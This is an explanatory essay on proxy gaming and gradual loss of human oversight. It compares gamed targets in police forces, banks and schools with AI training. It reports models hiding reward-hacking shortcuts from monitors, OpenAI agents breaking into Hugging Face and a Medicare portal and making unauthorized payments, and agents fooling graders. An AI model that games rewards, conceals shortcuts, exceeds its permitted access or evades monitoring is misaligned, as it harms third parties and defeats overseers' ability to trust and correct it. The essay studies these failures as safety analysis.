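*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. Words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate.

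If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start, of which 11 were silent, there were 126 at the end, of which 46 were silent. Someone who judged the repair by the model's reasoning would have concluded that it had worked.

To see how a penalty can have this effect, suppose an honest attempt at a task passes 40% of the time. A shortcut scores nothing if the grader catches it and passes 90% of the time otherwise. If the grader catches 80% of open shortcuts and 20% of concealed ones, the average scores are as follows.

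| Approach | Chance of being caught | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | – | 0.40 |
| Open shortcut | 80% | 0.18 |
| Concealed shortcut | 20% | 0.72 |

With the penalty, honesty scores higher than an open shortcut, but a concealed shortcut scores higher still. A harsher penalty for open shortcuts wouldn't change this. Honesty scores highest only if the grader catches more than 56% of concealed shortcuts.

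A penalty can remove a fault if detection is good enough. It may also do so when detection is poor, because a model that becomes honest early in training may never try to hide the fault. A developer who sees fewer signs of a fault can't tell from this alone whether the fault is gone or the model is hiding it.

Google's result comes from analyzing one existing run, and the model's reasoning still revealed nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. Google also discovered the problem, because it could look for cheating in the solutions, which the penalty had not spoiled as evidence the way it had spoiled the reasoning. This is a good reason to keep some measures out of training and use them only for checking, as a state might do with a survey of crime victims that has no effect on police budgets.

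### When repairs need repairing

Christiano expects people to eventually leave even the work of repairing failed measures to trial and error. That requires a way to score each repair, and the score is another proxy.

In the police example, officials at first read the longer crime report form, see what is wrong with it and ban it. After a few hundred such tricks, many of them too technical for officials to follow, the state uses an AI system to write the rules and scores it by how many cases of manipulation auditors find each year. That number falls if departments manipulate their figures less, but also if the new rules make manipulation harder to find. The state might then judge the auditors by whether their findings still hold up after five years, which is a better test but one that people can still game.

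More layers of checking help if they fail for different reasons. If each layer catches 90% of the failures that reach it, three layers let through only one in 1,000. But suppose every layer misses the same 5% of failures because they all rely on the same police database. Three layers then let through about 5.1% of failures, and adding more hardly helps. The regress is therefore dangerous mainly when every check relies on the same appearances. A single check that uses independent evidence can catch more failures than several additional auditors.

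Part of this may already be happening in AI development. Greenblatt observes that companies choose between training methods partly by how well the resulting models behave in use. This is trial and error applied to training methods, and it favors methods that remove bad behavior where the company looks. A model that games its training but behaves well elsewhere would do well under this selection. A model that hides its aims to gain power later would fit this description. Greenblatt notes that other kinds of model would fit it too, and that some training methods might substantially reduce the danger.

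AI will speed up some repairs, which weakens the argument. It can search records for suspicious patterns or draft a new rule in minutes, but it can't do much to shorten the time it takes to see whether the rule works. If police departments find one new trick a month and each repair takes a year to test, about 12 tricks will be in use at any time, even if every repair succeeds. If AI lets departments find ten tricks a month and testing still takes a year, the number rises to 120. To get back to 12, the state would have to find and fix each trick in about five weeks.

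### What people can still check

The regress begins only when people can no longer judge the results themselves. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay that Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic published in November 2025, argues that they haven't reached that point. Records of a model's work can be so long that reviewers need another model's help to find problems quickly. Hubinger attributes this to how much models do, not to any of it being fundamentally beyond human understanding. When people can tell from a record whether something is wrong, they can change the training and check again until the problem is gone.

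Hubinger extends this to the most worrying behavior researchers had seen, including models that pretended to share their developers' aims. In these cases, models stated their intentions in their reasoning or misbehaved openly in invented scenarios, so researchers could check whether a remedy worked.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks correction has already failed. Google's accident fits it quite well, since the silent shortcuts were still visible in the solutions. But people may not check everything they are able to check. The people in Wen and colleagues' experiment, for example, had at most ten minutes per answer. AI agents have also taken on much longer tasks since the essay appeared, so a thorough review takes more work.

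Hubinger doesn't expect the favorable situation to last. More capable models may act in ways too complex for people to evaluate, and there are signs that models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested. Developers would then have to get the training right without being able to check whether it worked. Hubinger hopes that studying models' internal computations will preserve some feedback, because a model that gets better at behaving well under observation doesn't necessarily get better at hiding those computations.

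Greenblatt's attempts to correct Claude's habit of leaving work unfinished are a small-scale example of repair. Instructions to Claude often failed because the model produced excuses for ignoring them. Greenblatt eventually found instructions that helped a lot, but they slowed the work and caused other problems. AI reviewers were also much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them to look for it and what kind to expect. They are therefore better at catching known kinds of cheating than new ones.

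In April 2026, Greenblatt nevertheless gave fairly optimistic forecasts for the following year:

- about a 70% chance that the faults described in the essay would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models
- about a 45% chance that they would be almost completely gone

These forecasts assume that tasks get harder as models improve, so finishing the old tasks more reliably wouldn't be enough. Greenblatt was more confident that models would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling their work. The lower cheating rates that Gray Swan measured in newer models also suggest improvement, but they cover only cheating that a benchmark can recognize.

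Greenblatt also thought it very likely that similar faults would persist on tasks that are very hard to check. These are tasks where experts often disagree, a program can't test the result, and judging an answer may take almost as much work as producing one. Greenblatt was less confident but expected the same on tasks where a quick review by an expert with AI help isn't enough to check the result.

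The two halves of this forecast are compatible, and together they make Christiano's claim more specific. Repairs can keep up with failures, and often get ahead of them, when someone can recognize a failure soon after it happens, but they are likely to fall behind when recognizing it takes years or experts can't agree that it is a failure. Helping Bob decide how to vote is closer to the case where experts can't agree, since people who disagree about politics will also disagree about which advice was good.

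## How long gamed targets went unnoticed in large organizations

Organizations can take years to notice that a measure has failed, even when the people gaming it are ordinary employees who could admit it. Six well-documented cases give some idea of how long it takes. New York's crime figures deserve the most attention because they can be checked against several independent records.

### New York's crime figures

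In 1994 the New York City Police Department (NYPD) introduced CompStat, a system in which precinct commanders had to account for up-to-date crime figures at regular meetings. The department compared commanders partly by these figures and often reassigned those who did badly. The meetings focused on index crimes, seven serious offenses that the police report to the FBI.

A commander could improve the figures by having officers record a serious crime as a lesser one. *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) quotes retired officers describing how police split a robbery into a larceny and an assault, both misdemeanors, or wrote up stolen goods as lost property. In 2004, Robert Zink, treasurer of the patrol officers' union, described another method, making it difficult or impossible to report a crime. Hobson's imaginary AI system did much the same with its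 longer crime report form.

Eterno and colleagues emailed 4,069 retired officers in 2012 to find out how common this was. About 48% replied, and the analysis covers 1,770 of them. The table shows how many knew of at least one report that someone had changed to make the figures look better, and how much pressure they remembered from management, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Year of retirement | Knew of a changed report | Pressure to downgrade index crimes | Pressure to report accurately |
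|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | 30.3% | 3.77 | 5.25 |
| 1994–2001 | 34.5% | 4.16 | 5.75 |
| 2002–2012 | 55.5% | 5.63 | 5.28 |

Officers were therefore changing reports well before CompStat, and the large increase came about eight years after it began. Pressure for accuracy and pressure for lower figures both rose in CompStat's early years, but pressure for accuracy later fell back.

The survey can't show how much crime the police hid, because an officer who knew of one altered report in a whole career counts the same as one who saw them every week. Some officers may also have only heard about the changes from others. And changing a report isn't always dishonest. In an earlier survey of retired officers of the rank of captain or above, 157 of 309 knew of changes to crime reports. In a follow-up question, 22.5% considered the changes ethical and 53.8% highly unethical, according to City Journal's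 *Compstat and Its Enemies*, a defense of the system.

### Nine years from the first warnings to the review

*Expert Report of Eli B. Silverman, Ph.D. & John A. Eterno, Ph.D.*, written for a police officer who was suing New York City, gives the most detailed timeline. In March 2004, *Newsday* examined a Bronx precinct where reported crime had fallen 26% in three years. It rose 11% in the ten weeks after the commander left. The same month, two police unions said that downgrading crimes to lesser offenses was widespread and that everyone in the department knew about it. They cited another precinct, where a reported 7% decrease had turned out to be a 50% increase.

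Mark Pomerantz, who chaired the city's commission on police corruption, asked to see the crime reports. The police department refused, the mayor backed the department, and Pomerantz resigned in 2005.

In 2000, the state comptroller concluded that officials could be reasonably sure that New York City's police crime data were accurate, according to The New York Sun's *City Police Crime Statistics Trustworthy, Researchers Say*. The outside researchers cited in the article also approved of the police department's audits, but they hadn't watched the auditors choose their samples or tested whether the sampling was accurate.

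In 2009 an officer named Adrian Schoolcraft secretly recorded a supervisor in Brooklyn's 81st Precinct telling officers not to take a robbery report if the victim wouldn't go back to the station to see detectives. An internal investigation confirmed nearly all of Schoolcraft's allegations in June 2010, but the department kept the result secret until a reporter obtained it in 2012.

The police commissioner, Raymond Kelly, appointed three former federal prosecutors in January 2011 to review how the department audited its figures. ABC7 New York reported that they had six months to complete the review. The department published their report in July 2013, about nine years after the unions' warning.

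New York had already had a longer delay. *Here's the real subway crime* (Levitt, 1998) reports that in January 1998 an earlier commissioner announced that the police had underreported subway crime by 20% for three decades. The commissioner blamed a flaw in the system, an explanation that Levitt ridiculed. The Daily News had requested the records the previous August, and NYPD Confidential reports that the city released them only after the paper threatened to sue. A former member of the administration said that releasing them might have "cast doubt" on the citywide figures.

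### What the review committee found

The committee used the department's own audits to estimate how many serious crimes officers had misclassified. Morganteen (2013) reports that more than 2,000 grand larcenies were missing from the 2009 total. According to DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013), about 619 felony assaults were also missing that year, compared with more than 16,000 that the police had counted. That is an error of a little under 4%.

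The corrections made only a small difference to the yearly trends.

| Change from 2009 to 2010 | As reported | As corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | +4.8% | +5.4% |
| Felony assault | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Burglary | −4.3% | −4.0% |
| Grand larceny | −3.6% | −2.9% |

All four corrections go in the same direction, which would be a little surprising if the errors were accidental. These estimates are probably too low, because an audit of written reports can't find a crime that an officer refused to write down. The committee also had no power to demand documents.

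The committee concluded that pressure from above had not caused the manipulation, because everyone it interviewed denied feeling any. Morganteen reports Eterno's objection that the officers and commanders it interviewed came from only four precincts, all chosen by the department. The anonymous survey is better evidence on this point.

The review also found that the department had promised to retrain officers who made egregious errors but had no way of tracking whether it did. As recently as July 2026, Lane reported in *Crime is mostly down in NYC* that audited figures often give a different picture from the figures police first announce.

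### Was the fall in crime 80% or 40%?

Clarke uses CompStat as an example of a proxy that may have done more harm than good. Citing a podcast, he writes that the reported crime rate in New York was down 80% one year, while officers said in interviews that it was really down only about 40%.

The NYPD reported that index crime had fallen by about 80% since 1990, not in a single year. Eterno and colleagues, who give the figure as 79.67%, asked retired officers whether they were confident in a fall of that size, and 58.2% said no. Any estimate of 40% from officers would be an opinion about a citywide total that none of them could observe, so it needs checking against other records.

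A true fall of only 40% is hard to believe. Suppose there were 100 serious crimes in 1990 for every 20 the police count now. If the true fall was 40%, there are now 60, and the police are leaving two in three out of the figures. The committee estimated one in 27 for felony assault. If the police had hidden 4% of serious crimes at the end of the period and none at the start, the true fall would be 79.2% instead of 80%.

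The timing also counts against manipulation as the main explanation for the fall in crime. Silverman and Eterno write that crime was already down 60% by 2002, before the period in which retired officers reported the most manipulation. Even if the whole decline after 2002 had been fictitious, crime would still have fallen by 60%. Gotham Gazette's *Why Is There A Plunge In Crime?* (2004) reports that two statisticians at the US Department of Justice compared different sources for 1991 to 2002 and that crime had fallen massively in all of them.

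The best checks come from organizations that count the same events without the police. Zimring (2011), in *The City that Became Safe*, compared police figures with several such records for the years since 1990:

- The police reported an 82% fall in homicide, and the yearly trend in health department records matched theirs almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.999).
- They reported a 94% fall in car theft, while insurance claims suggested a fall of just over 90%.
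- They reported an 84% fall in robbery, and the number of people killed in robberies, which is much harder to hide, fell by even more.

Scientific American's *How New York City Beat Crime*, also by Zimring, adds that victim surveys confirm the falls in robbery and burglary.

The Society Pages reports that from 1993 to 2009, car theft fell 90% and homicide 76%, but grand larceny fell only about 55%. Grand larceny is among the easiest crimes to downgrade, because an officer can write a lower value for the stolen property, so it should have fallen the most if gaming had produced most of the decline.

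Assault is the exception, because hospital and police figures moved in opposite directions. Eterno and colleagues point out that emergency room visits for assault rose 90%, from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial decline. Visits for firearm assaults rose from 224 to 514. The hospital counts look incomplete, however. New York still had 471 homicides in 2009, after years of decline, and more people usually survive shootings than die from them, so 224 is far too low. Some of the increase may therefore come from better recording in hospitals. Still, the discrepancy is a reason to trust the police figures for assault less than those for homicide.

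### How the figures can drift without any gaming

The victim survey also shows a distortion that audits of police reports would miss. Each year, the US government asks a sample of households whether anyone was a victim of crime and whether they told the police. Xie, Chauhan and colleagues used this survey in *Justice at a Crossroads in New York City* to track crime in the city from 1996 to 2022. Vital City's *Crime Victims Can Help Point the Way Forward* summarizes the results. Nonfatal violent crime fell 61%, from 38 to 15 per 1,000 residents, and property crime fell 38%, from 161 to 100.

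The share of these crimes that victims reported to the police fell too, from 49% to 35% for violent crime and from 31% to 21% for property crime. Multiplying each crime rate by the share reported gives the rate of crimes the police would have heard about. That rate fell 72% for violent crime, from 18.6 to about 5.3 per 1,000, and 58% for property crime, from about 50 to 21. Police figures would therefore have overstated the fall in both types of crime even if the police had recorded every report honestly.

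The 38% fall in property crime isn't comparable with Clarke's figure, because the survey results start in 1996, after some of the steepest declines, and include minor thefts that are not index crimes. The fall in violence since 1996 is also large by national standards, although crime was falling everywhere. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Criminal Victimization, 2004* reports that violent crime fell 57% nationally from 1993 to 2004 and property crime fell 50%.

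It isn't clear how much of the drop in reporting the police caused. Among victims of violence who didn't report it, or who explained why they didn't, the share who said the police wouldn't help rose from 7% in the late 1990s to 16% in the early 2020s. But *Area Differences and Time Trends in Crime Reporting*, which covers 1979 to 2004, found that this answer became much less common in New York between the early 1990s and 2004. It also found that reporting had increased less in New York than in other metropolitan areas, so police figures may overstate New York's lead over them in reducing nonlethal violence.

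The true fall in serious crime was probably somewhat less than 80% and well above 40%. The evidence is strong for homicide, car theft and robbery, and much weaker for assault and larceny.

### Police-recorded crime in England and Wales

England and Wales had a better second measure than New York because a large national survey records people's experiences of crime every year. For a long time, the survey and the police figures were roughly consistent. In January 2013, the Office for National Statistics compared the crimes that both sources cover and found that the police figures had been falling roughly twice as fast as the survey's since about 2007.

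Police forces had spent much of the previous decade under national and local targets for reducing crime. Rodger Patrick, a retired chief inspector, described the resulting tricks in a 2009 doctoral thesis. One, known as "cuffing", was to avoid recording a crime at all. In November 2013 James Patrick, a serving London police officer, told a parliamentary committee that the police were underrecording serious offenses, including rape.

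The UK Statistics Authority withdrew the National Statistics designation, its mark of quality, from police-recorded crime statistics in January 2014. That November, an audit by the police inspectorate estimated that the police had failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The figure was 33% for violent crimes and 26% for sexual offenses. Inspectors found some evidence of pressure from targets but also a lot of poor training and supervision, so gaming doesn't explain the whole 19%.

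This is a much larger error than New York's review committee found, probably in part because the methods differed. The British inspectors started from records of people's calls and checked whether a crime report followed, while the American audits mostly started from reports officers had already written.

### Bank accounts, cars, school tests and waiting lists

Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, measured its success partly by how many products each customer had, and aimed for eight. Branch employees with high sales quotas opened accounts and ordered cards that customers hadn't asked for. The US Department of Justice later traced the misconduct back to 2002. According to an inquiry commissioned by the bank's directors, an internal investigator warned in 2004 that cases of sales gaming had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680. The Los Angeles Times published employees' accounts in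 December 2013, and regulators fined the bank in September 2016. By then, the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over such practices.

Volkswagen had to keep its diesel cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides below the US limit in a laboratory test. In 2006, its engineers designed software that recognized the test and turned the emission controls down at other times. According to the company's 2017 plea agreement, some of them objected. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements from cars driven on ordinary roads. One car emitted up to 35 times the limit. Volkswagen offered technical excuses for more than a year before admitting the deception in September 2015.

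The Atlanta school district set each school targets for the state's tests, and principals who missed them could lose their jobs. Teachers and principals erased pupils' wrong answers and filled in the right ones. In 2008, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution drew attention to improbable gains, and the state then counted erasures on the answer sheets. Investigators appointed by the governor reported in July 2011 that they had found cheating at 44 of the 56 schools they examined, some of it dating back to 2001. They implicated 178 educators and concluded that the district had received warnings since late 2005.

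The US Department of Veterans Affairs wanted its hospitals to see patients within 14 days, and waiting times counted toward managers' performance reviews. Some schedulers recorded the first available date as the date the patient had wanted, which made the wait look like zero. Others kept patients off the official list. The department's inspector general had already found unreliable waiting times in 2005, and in 2010 a senior official sent hospitals a list of the tricks and told them to stop using them. Most of the public learned of the problem in April 2014, when a retired doctor, Sam Foote, spoke out about the hospital in Phoenix. Investigators then checked 226 patients there and found that they had waited an average of 115 days for a first appointment, while the hospital had reported 24.

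### How long it took

The dates below are approximate, especially for when gaming began, because inquiries usually establish only that it was happening by a certain year.

| Case | Under way by | Warning from an insider | Wide public exposure | Official confirmation | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York crime figures | Before 1994 | 2004 | 2004 | 2013 | Unions, secret recordings, surveys of retired officers |
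| Crime figures in England and Wales | 2007 | 2009 | 2013 | 2014 | Victim survey, police whistleblowers |
| Wells Fargo accounts | 2002 | 2004 | 2013 | 2016 | Employees who spoke to a newspaper |
| Volkswagen emissions | 2006 | 2006 | 2014 | 2015 | Emission tests on the road |
| Atlanta school tests | 2001 | 2005 | 2008 | 2011 | Analysis of score gains and erasures |
| Veterans' waiting times | 2005 | 2005 | 2014 | 2014 | A retired doctor |

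Official confirmation came between five and twelve years after an insider's warning, most often nine. In every case, many people inside knew long before the authorities acted, since somebody had to alter the reports or write the software. At Wells Fargo, Volkswagen and the veterans' hospitals, the knowledge stayed inside for eight or nine years. In New York, the unions made their accusation publicly, but the authorities still took nine years to confirm it because the department controlled the evidence.

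An independent second measure was decisive in exposing the gaming at Volkswagen and in Atlanta, and important in England and Wales. Insiders were decisive in the other three cases. Both routes have weaknesses. Schoolcraft's superiors had him taken to a psychiatric ward, where he spent six days, and the department suspended or transferred other officers who spoke out. Exposure by insiders also requires employees who know how the figures are made, and an organization that left the work to AI would have fewer of them.

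A second measure works best if nobody gains from raising it. Nobody's promotion depended on the victim survey or on what a Volkswagen emitted on a California highway. But such measures can be slow. Xie and colleagues had to average three years of data at a time because the survey reaches so few victims in one city. A three-year average can't reveal a new trick within months. Statisticians took about six years to publish the gap in the British figures. Road tests could have exposed Volkswagen much sooner if anyone had run them.

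### The cases nobody found

A table like this can include only gaming that somebody discovered. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, estimates how much corporate fraud goes undetected.

"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Andersen's clients all had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for anything Andersen had missed, and investors and journalists were suspicious of these companies too. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, any extra fraud found among them shows how much normally stays hidden.

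Dyck and colleagues estimate that around 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in a given year, and that ordinary scrutiny exposes about a third of those committing fraud. They estimated the detection rate by comparing Andersen's former clients, which came under intense scrutiny, with other companies. For example, suppose each group has 1,000 companies and 100 in each are committing fraud. If intense scrutiny exposes all 100 among Andersen's former clients and ordinary scrutiny exposes 33 among the others, the normal detection rate is one third.

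The method probably overstates detection, because even the new auditors will have missed some fraud. If they had found only 80 of the 100 cases, the method would give a detection rate of 41% when the true rate was 33%. It would understate detection if Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest, but Dyck and colleagues found no sign of that in earlier years.

The estimate covers securities fraud at large companies, and the detection rate for gamed targets in police forces or schools could be quite different. Much gaming breaks no law, so fewer people are looking for it. If the rate were similar, most cases would never be discovered, and the nine years in the table would apply only to the minority that were.

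The sample is also skewed in the other direction, because a manager who notices a bad target after two months and drops it doesn't cause a scandal or prompt an inquiry. The table therefore leaves out both the quickest corrections and the failures nobody ever noticed, and it can't show which are more common.

### Whether the goals improved anyway

Crime fell enormously in New York while officers were manipulating the figures, but it is uncertain how much CompStat contributed. Zimring attributes about half of the decline to national trends and much of the rest to changes in policing. He lists CompStat as "probably effective" but considers its specific effect impossible to prove. The evidence doesn't favor Clarke's view that pressure to meet the targets may have made cities less safe than they would otherwise have been. Still, victims suffered when the police refused to take their reports, and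 many of the people the police stopped on the street may have suffered too. The police made more than half a million of these stops in 2009 alone.

Crime in England and Wales also fell by more than half between 1995 and 2014, according to the victim survey. Atlanta's pupils made real progress on a federal test that carried no rewards for their schools, even though many of their state scores were false.

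At the other three organizations, gaming largely replaced the work that the targets were supposed to encourage. Volkswagen's cars polluted far more than the law allowed, veterans in Phoenix waited almost four months, and Wells Fargo's customers got nothing from accounts they didn't know they had. The police and the schools manipulated figures on top of real improvements, and because people could see those improvements, the manipulation was harder to spot.

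## Whether the drift would be gradual and hidden

Many employees at Wells Fargo knew about the fake accounts years before customers or regulators did, so a failure can be obvious to some people and hidden from others. Christiano's 2019 story runs together four questions about the drift:

- Is the change slow?
- Can anyone see it?
- Do people agree that it is happening and that it is bad?
- Do they notice in time to do something about it?

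How quickly a problem develops, how visible it is and whether people correct it in time can vary separately. Climate change has been slow, and some scientists saw it early, but Clarke points out that scientists reached a consensus on its human causes only in the 1990s, too late to prevent some irreversible damage. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o, by contrast, appeared suddenly, was easy to see and was gone within days. In the drift Christiano describes, change is slow, people mostly notice only a vague unease, experts disagree, and no one corrects the problem before it is too late.

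### Why good figures would be little comfort

The main reason to expect a hidden drift is that people would judge their society by the same indicators that AI systems were raising. Clarke's examples are reported sense of security, health statistics, life satisfaction and GDP. Anyone who thought things were going well could cite all of these, while critics might have only a feeling that the world wasn't as good as it could be. Clarke also worries that AI-generated misinformation could do damage without convincing anyone, by distracting people who were trying to work out what was wrong.

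Comparing countries might not help either, because looking prosperous is one of the targets in Christiano's story. A country that restricted AI would look worse than its neighbors, partly because it really would be poorer and partly because its neighbors' AI systems would be better at making a country look rich.

Christiano's videos that still look fine after things have gone badly wrong could be genuine. For example, a recording of a city council might show its members calmly debating and voting, but it wouldn't show that an AI system had written all their briefings to get that result.

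A commenter objected that AI systems might tamper with the cameras instead. Christiano replied that most ways of corrupting a sensor involve intermediate steps that hint at the tampering, and that a weaker AI system could recognize and penalize those hints. He expected this defense to fail eventually, but quite late.

The trouble with this argument is that a society where everything only looks fine is hard to distinguish from one where everything is fine. If life satisfaction would rise in both, its rise isn't evidence for either. Christiano predicts some public discontent, but people complain about the direction of society in most periods. The case for hidden drift is therefore mainly a reason to distrust some reassuring evidence, and it doesn't show that drift is happening.

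### A gradual change could be over in a year

Christiano expects potentially catastrophic AI to arrive only shortly before an extremely rapid acceleration of technology. The period in which people lose control could then look brief to an onlooker, with an open takeover by machines soon afterward. He guessed that the gap might be on the order of a year, depending on how early alignment fails. Part I of the 2019 post could easily suggest a decline lasting generations, since it ends with humanity spreading through the stars. Christiano later said that Part I was misleading in this respect and called that last sentence the worst offender.

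He wrote about the slow part because he thought that it contained people's last chance to change the outcome, and that it would be far too late by the time robot armies appeared.

"Gradual" here means that the change happens in many small steps with no obvious break, though it could still be very fast. Clarke quotes Christiano as expecting a future like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took about 80 years, a change at that speed would take between ten months and eight years.

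A fast change can also go unnoticed without any deception. An annual statistic provides only one new figure in a year. In police forces, companies and schools, authorities typically took nine years to confirm gaming that insiders had already reported. At that pace, Christiano's year would end long before they confirmed a problem.

### Too fast or too slow for a warning

Clarke argues that if change is very fast, the first serious warning may be the catastrophe itself. If change is very slow, warnings may not appear, or people may ignore them. Clarke suspects that climate change would have prompted more collective action if its effects had arrived sooner.

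A simple model shows how narrow the range could be between drift too slow to notice and drift too fast to fix in time. Suppose we could score people's control over their society out of 100, and that a loss of 60 points would be permanent. Suppose also that people notice a problem only when the score has fallen 10 points in five years, and that they then need ten years to fix it.

| Loss per year | When people notice | Time left to act | Outcome |
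|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Never | – | Too slow to notice |
| 3 points | After 3.3 years | 16.7 years | Fixed in time |
| 5 points | After 2 years | 10 years | Fixed just in time |
| 20 points | After 6 months | 2.5 years | Too late |

With these made-up numbers, people succeed only if the loss is between 2 and 5 points a year. If optimized indicators hide half of the loss, people notice only after losing 20 points, and they succeed only if the loss is 4 points a year. Better records help when the loss is slow. People who compared the present with 20 years ago would notice a loss of 1 point a year with 50 years to spare. Records don't help with the fast loss in the last row of the table, where only a faster response would.

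Clarke is very uncertain which extreme is more likely with AI, but leans toward thinking faster change is worse, because institutions move slowly even when people are alarmed. Clarke's proposals include describing in advance what early warnings would look like, so that people recognize them.

### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

The best recent evidence on whether AI failures stay hidden comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events to May 12, when an agent that was supposed to be working alone left a message for others on an internal server. Staff on one team noticed such messages in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage on that server in early July didn't know about the messages or understand their significance. The break-in followed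 within days. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on July 20, after one of its own security alerts, and told the public the next day.

OpenAI then searched its records for similar behavior. By mid-October it had published 19 cases, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an agent made an unauthorized payment from a cryptocurrency wallet on June 26, and OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

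The delay after the breach of an Australian Medicare data portal is the best documented, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates. An agent researching medical spending broke into the portal on June 19 and retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no sign that it had accessed patients' records. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, 54 days later. The company took another 29 days to email the responsible agency, and the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours because it was sent to an address meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, which was 92 days after the breach. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026) reports his criticism of OpenAI's delay.

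Some of the delay was OpenAI's choice. Its agents had also taken over a German coding wiki, reportedly making more than 15,000 edits from mid-May onward. The company knew about this for weeks before outside researchers made it public. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Later in September, the company published six cases under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

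These failures were fast and left detailed records, often including doubts the agents expressed about what they were doing. They went unnoticed mostly because nobody was looking. OpenAI found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but that system wasn't running on those tests. Discovery still took weeks or months, compared with years in the human organizations, but the agents also moved much faster, taking only about two months to get from the first message to the break-in.

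A proxy failure can be fast and visible, and other AI systems can sometimes report it. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. One agent found a way to fool the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. Although the agents were told not to cheat, 14% did, but about a quarter reported the cheating.

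Outsiders depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from a search of public documents. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The descriptions often gave too little detail to judge a case well. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US so far wouldn't cover events like these.

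### Whether these failures are warnings of drift

There is a good argument that agents break into computers for the same reason that charities end up with flattering surveys. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had no goal of their own. They were trying to score well on a test and looked for the answers elsewhere. OpenAI calls this kind of cheating a primary driver of the incident. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

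Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking for days to satisfy a check that didn't exist. So they were optimizing what they imagined the score to be, and they did considerable harm to everyone else in the process.

Training may have encouraged this by rewarding cheating that the graders missed, as Yoshua Bengio argues in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common and earned rewards during a training run that contributed to the model most responsible. In another case OpenAI published, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls to download 24 years of hospital data, and the automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct.

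A break-in, however, has a victim, breaks a law and leaves traces that a security team can recognize. Drift of the kind Christiano describes may lack all three. The remedies also differ. OpenAI found that running its agents with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, but this wouldn't stop an AI adviser from writing reports that please its readers. Most of the company's other measures concern isolation and monitoring. It is also developing graders that address the flawed score by assessing how an agent completed a task and rewarding it for stopping when the task is impossible.

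Fixing small failures could even remove useful warnings. Christiano suggests in Part II of his post that if people are good at catching small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one. They would then have little to persuade them to take expensive precautions before a failure too large to reverse.

Frequent warnings can also lose their force. "We have become numb to all this," the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on the blog thezvi in July, about an earlier OpenAI report on misbehaving models. Mowshowitz was glad the company had paused internal use of a model and explained why, but thought people now responded to misalignment only when it interfered with a product. The Hugging Face incident produced a stronger reaction. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold.

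The incidents are good evidence that agents will pursue a flawed score well past what their principals want, and that a company can miss this for months. They are much weaker evidence on whether many such failures would change a society's direction. OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the July incident, so its later searches were best at finding similar cases. People may wrongly conclude from a list of 19 dramatic incidents that misaligned AI always looks dramatic.

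### Are AI systems easier to inspect than people?

How easily a drift could go unnoticed depends partly on whether anyone can find out why an AI system did something. Clarke argued in a 2020 post that human institutions are at least somewhat open to inspection, so people who tamper with a measure tend to get caught, as some did in New York's police department. AI systems are harder to interpret, so they might be caught less often.

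Rohin Shah objected in the comments that machine learning systems are far more interpretable than humans, so an institution that replaced individual employees with AI systems would be about as easy to understand as before. He agreed that a single system replacing a whole institution would probably be more opaque, but thought Christiano's scenario was closer to replacing people one by one, at least while there was still time to prevent the failure.

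Another commenter, Ofer, wasn't convinced. Researchers can examine an AI system's internal numbers more easily than a brain, but that isn't what people usually want to know. It is easier to find out why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, because you can ask the editor or consult other editors. Ofer also worried about AI systems influencing each other across institutions, for example when one advises a chief executive and another advises the regulator. The systems might do this through a channel that people wouldn't recognize as communication.

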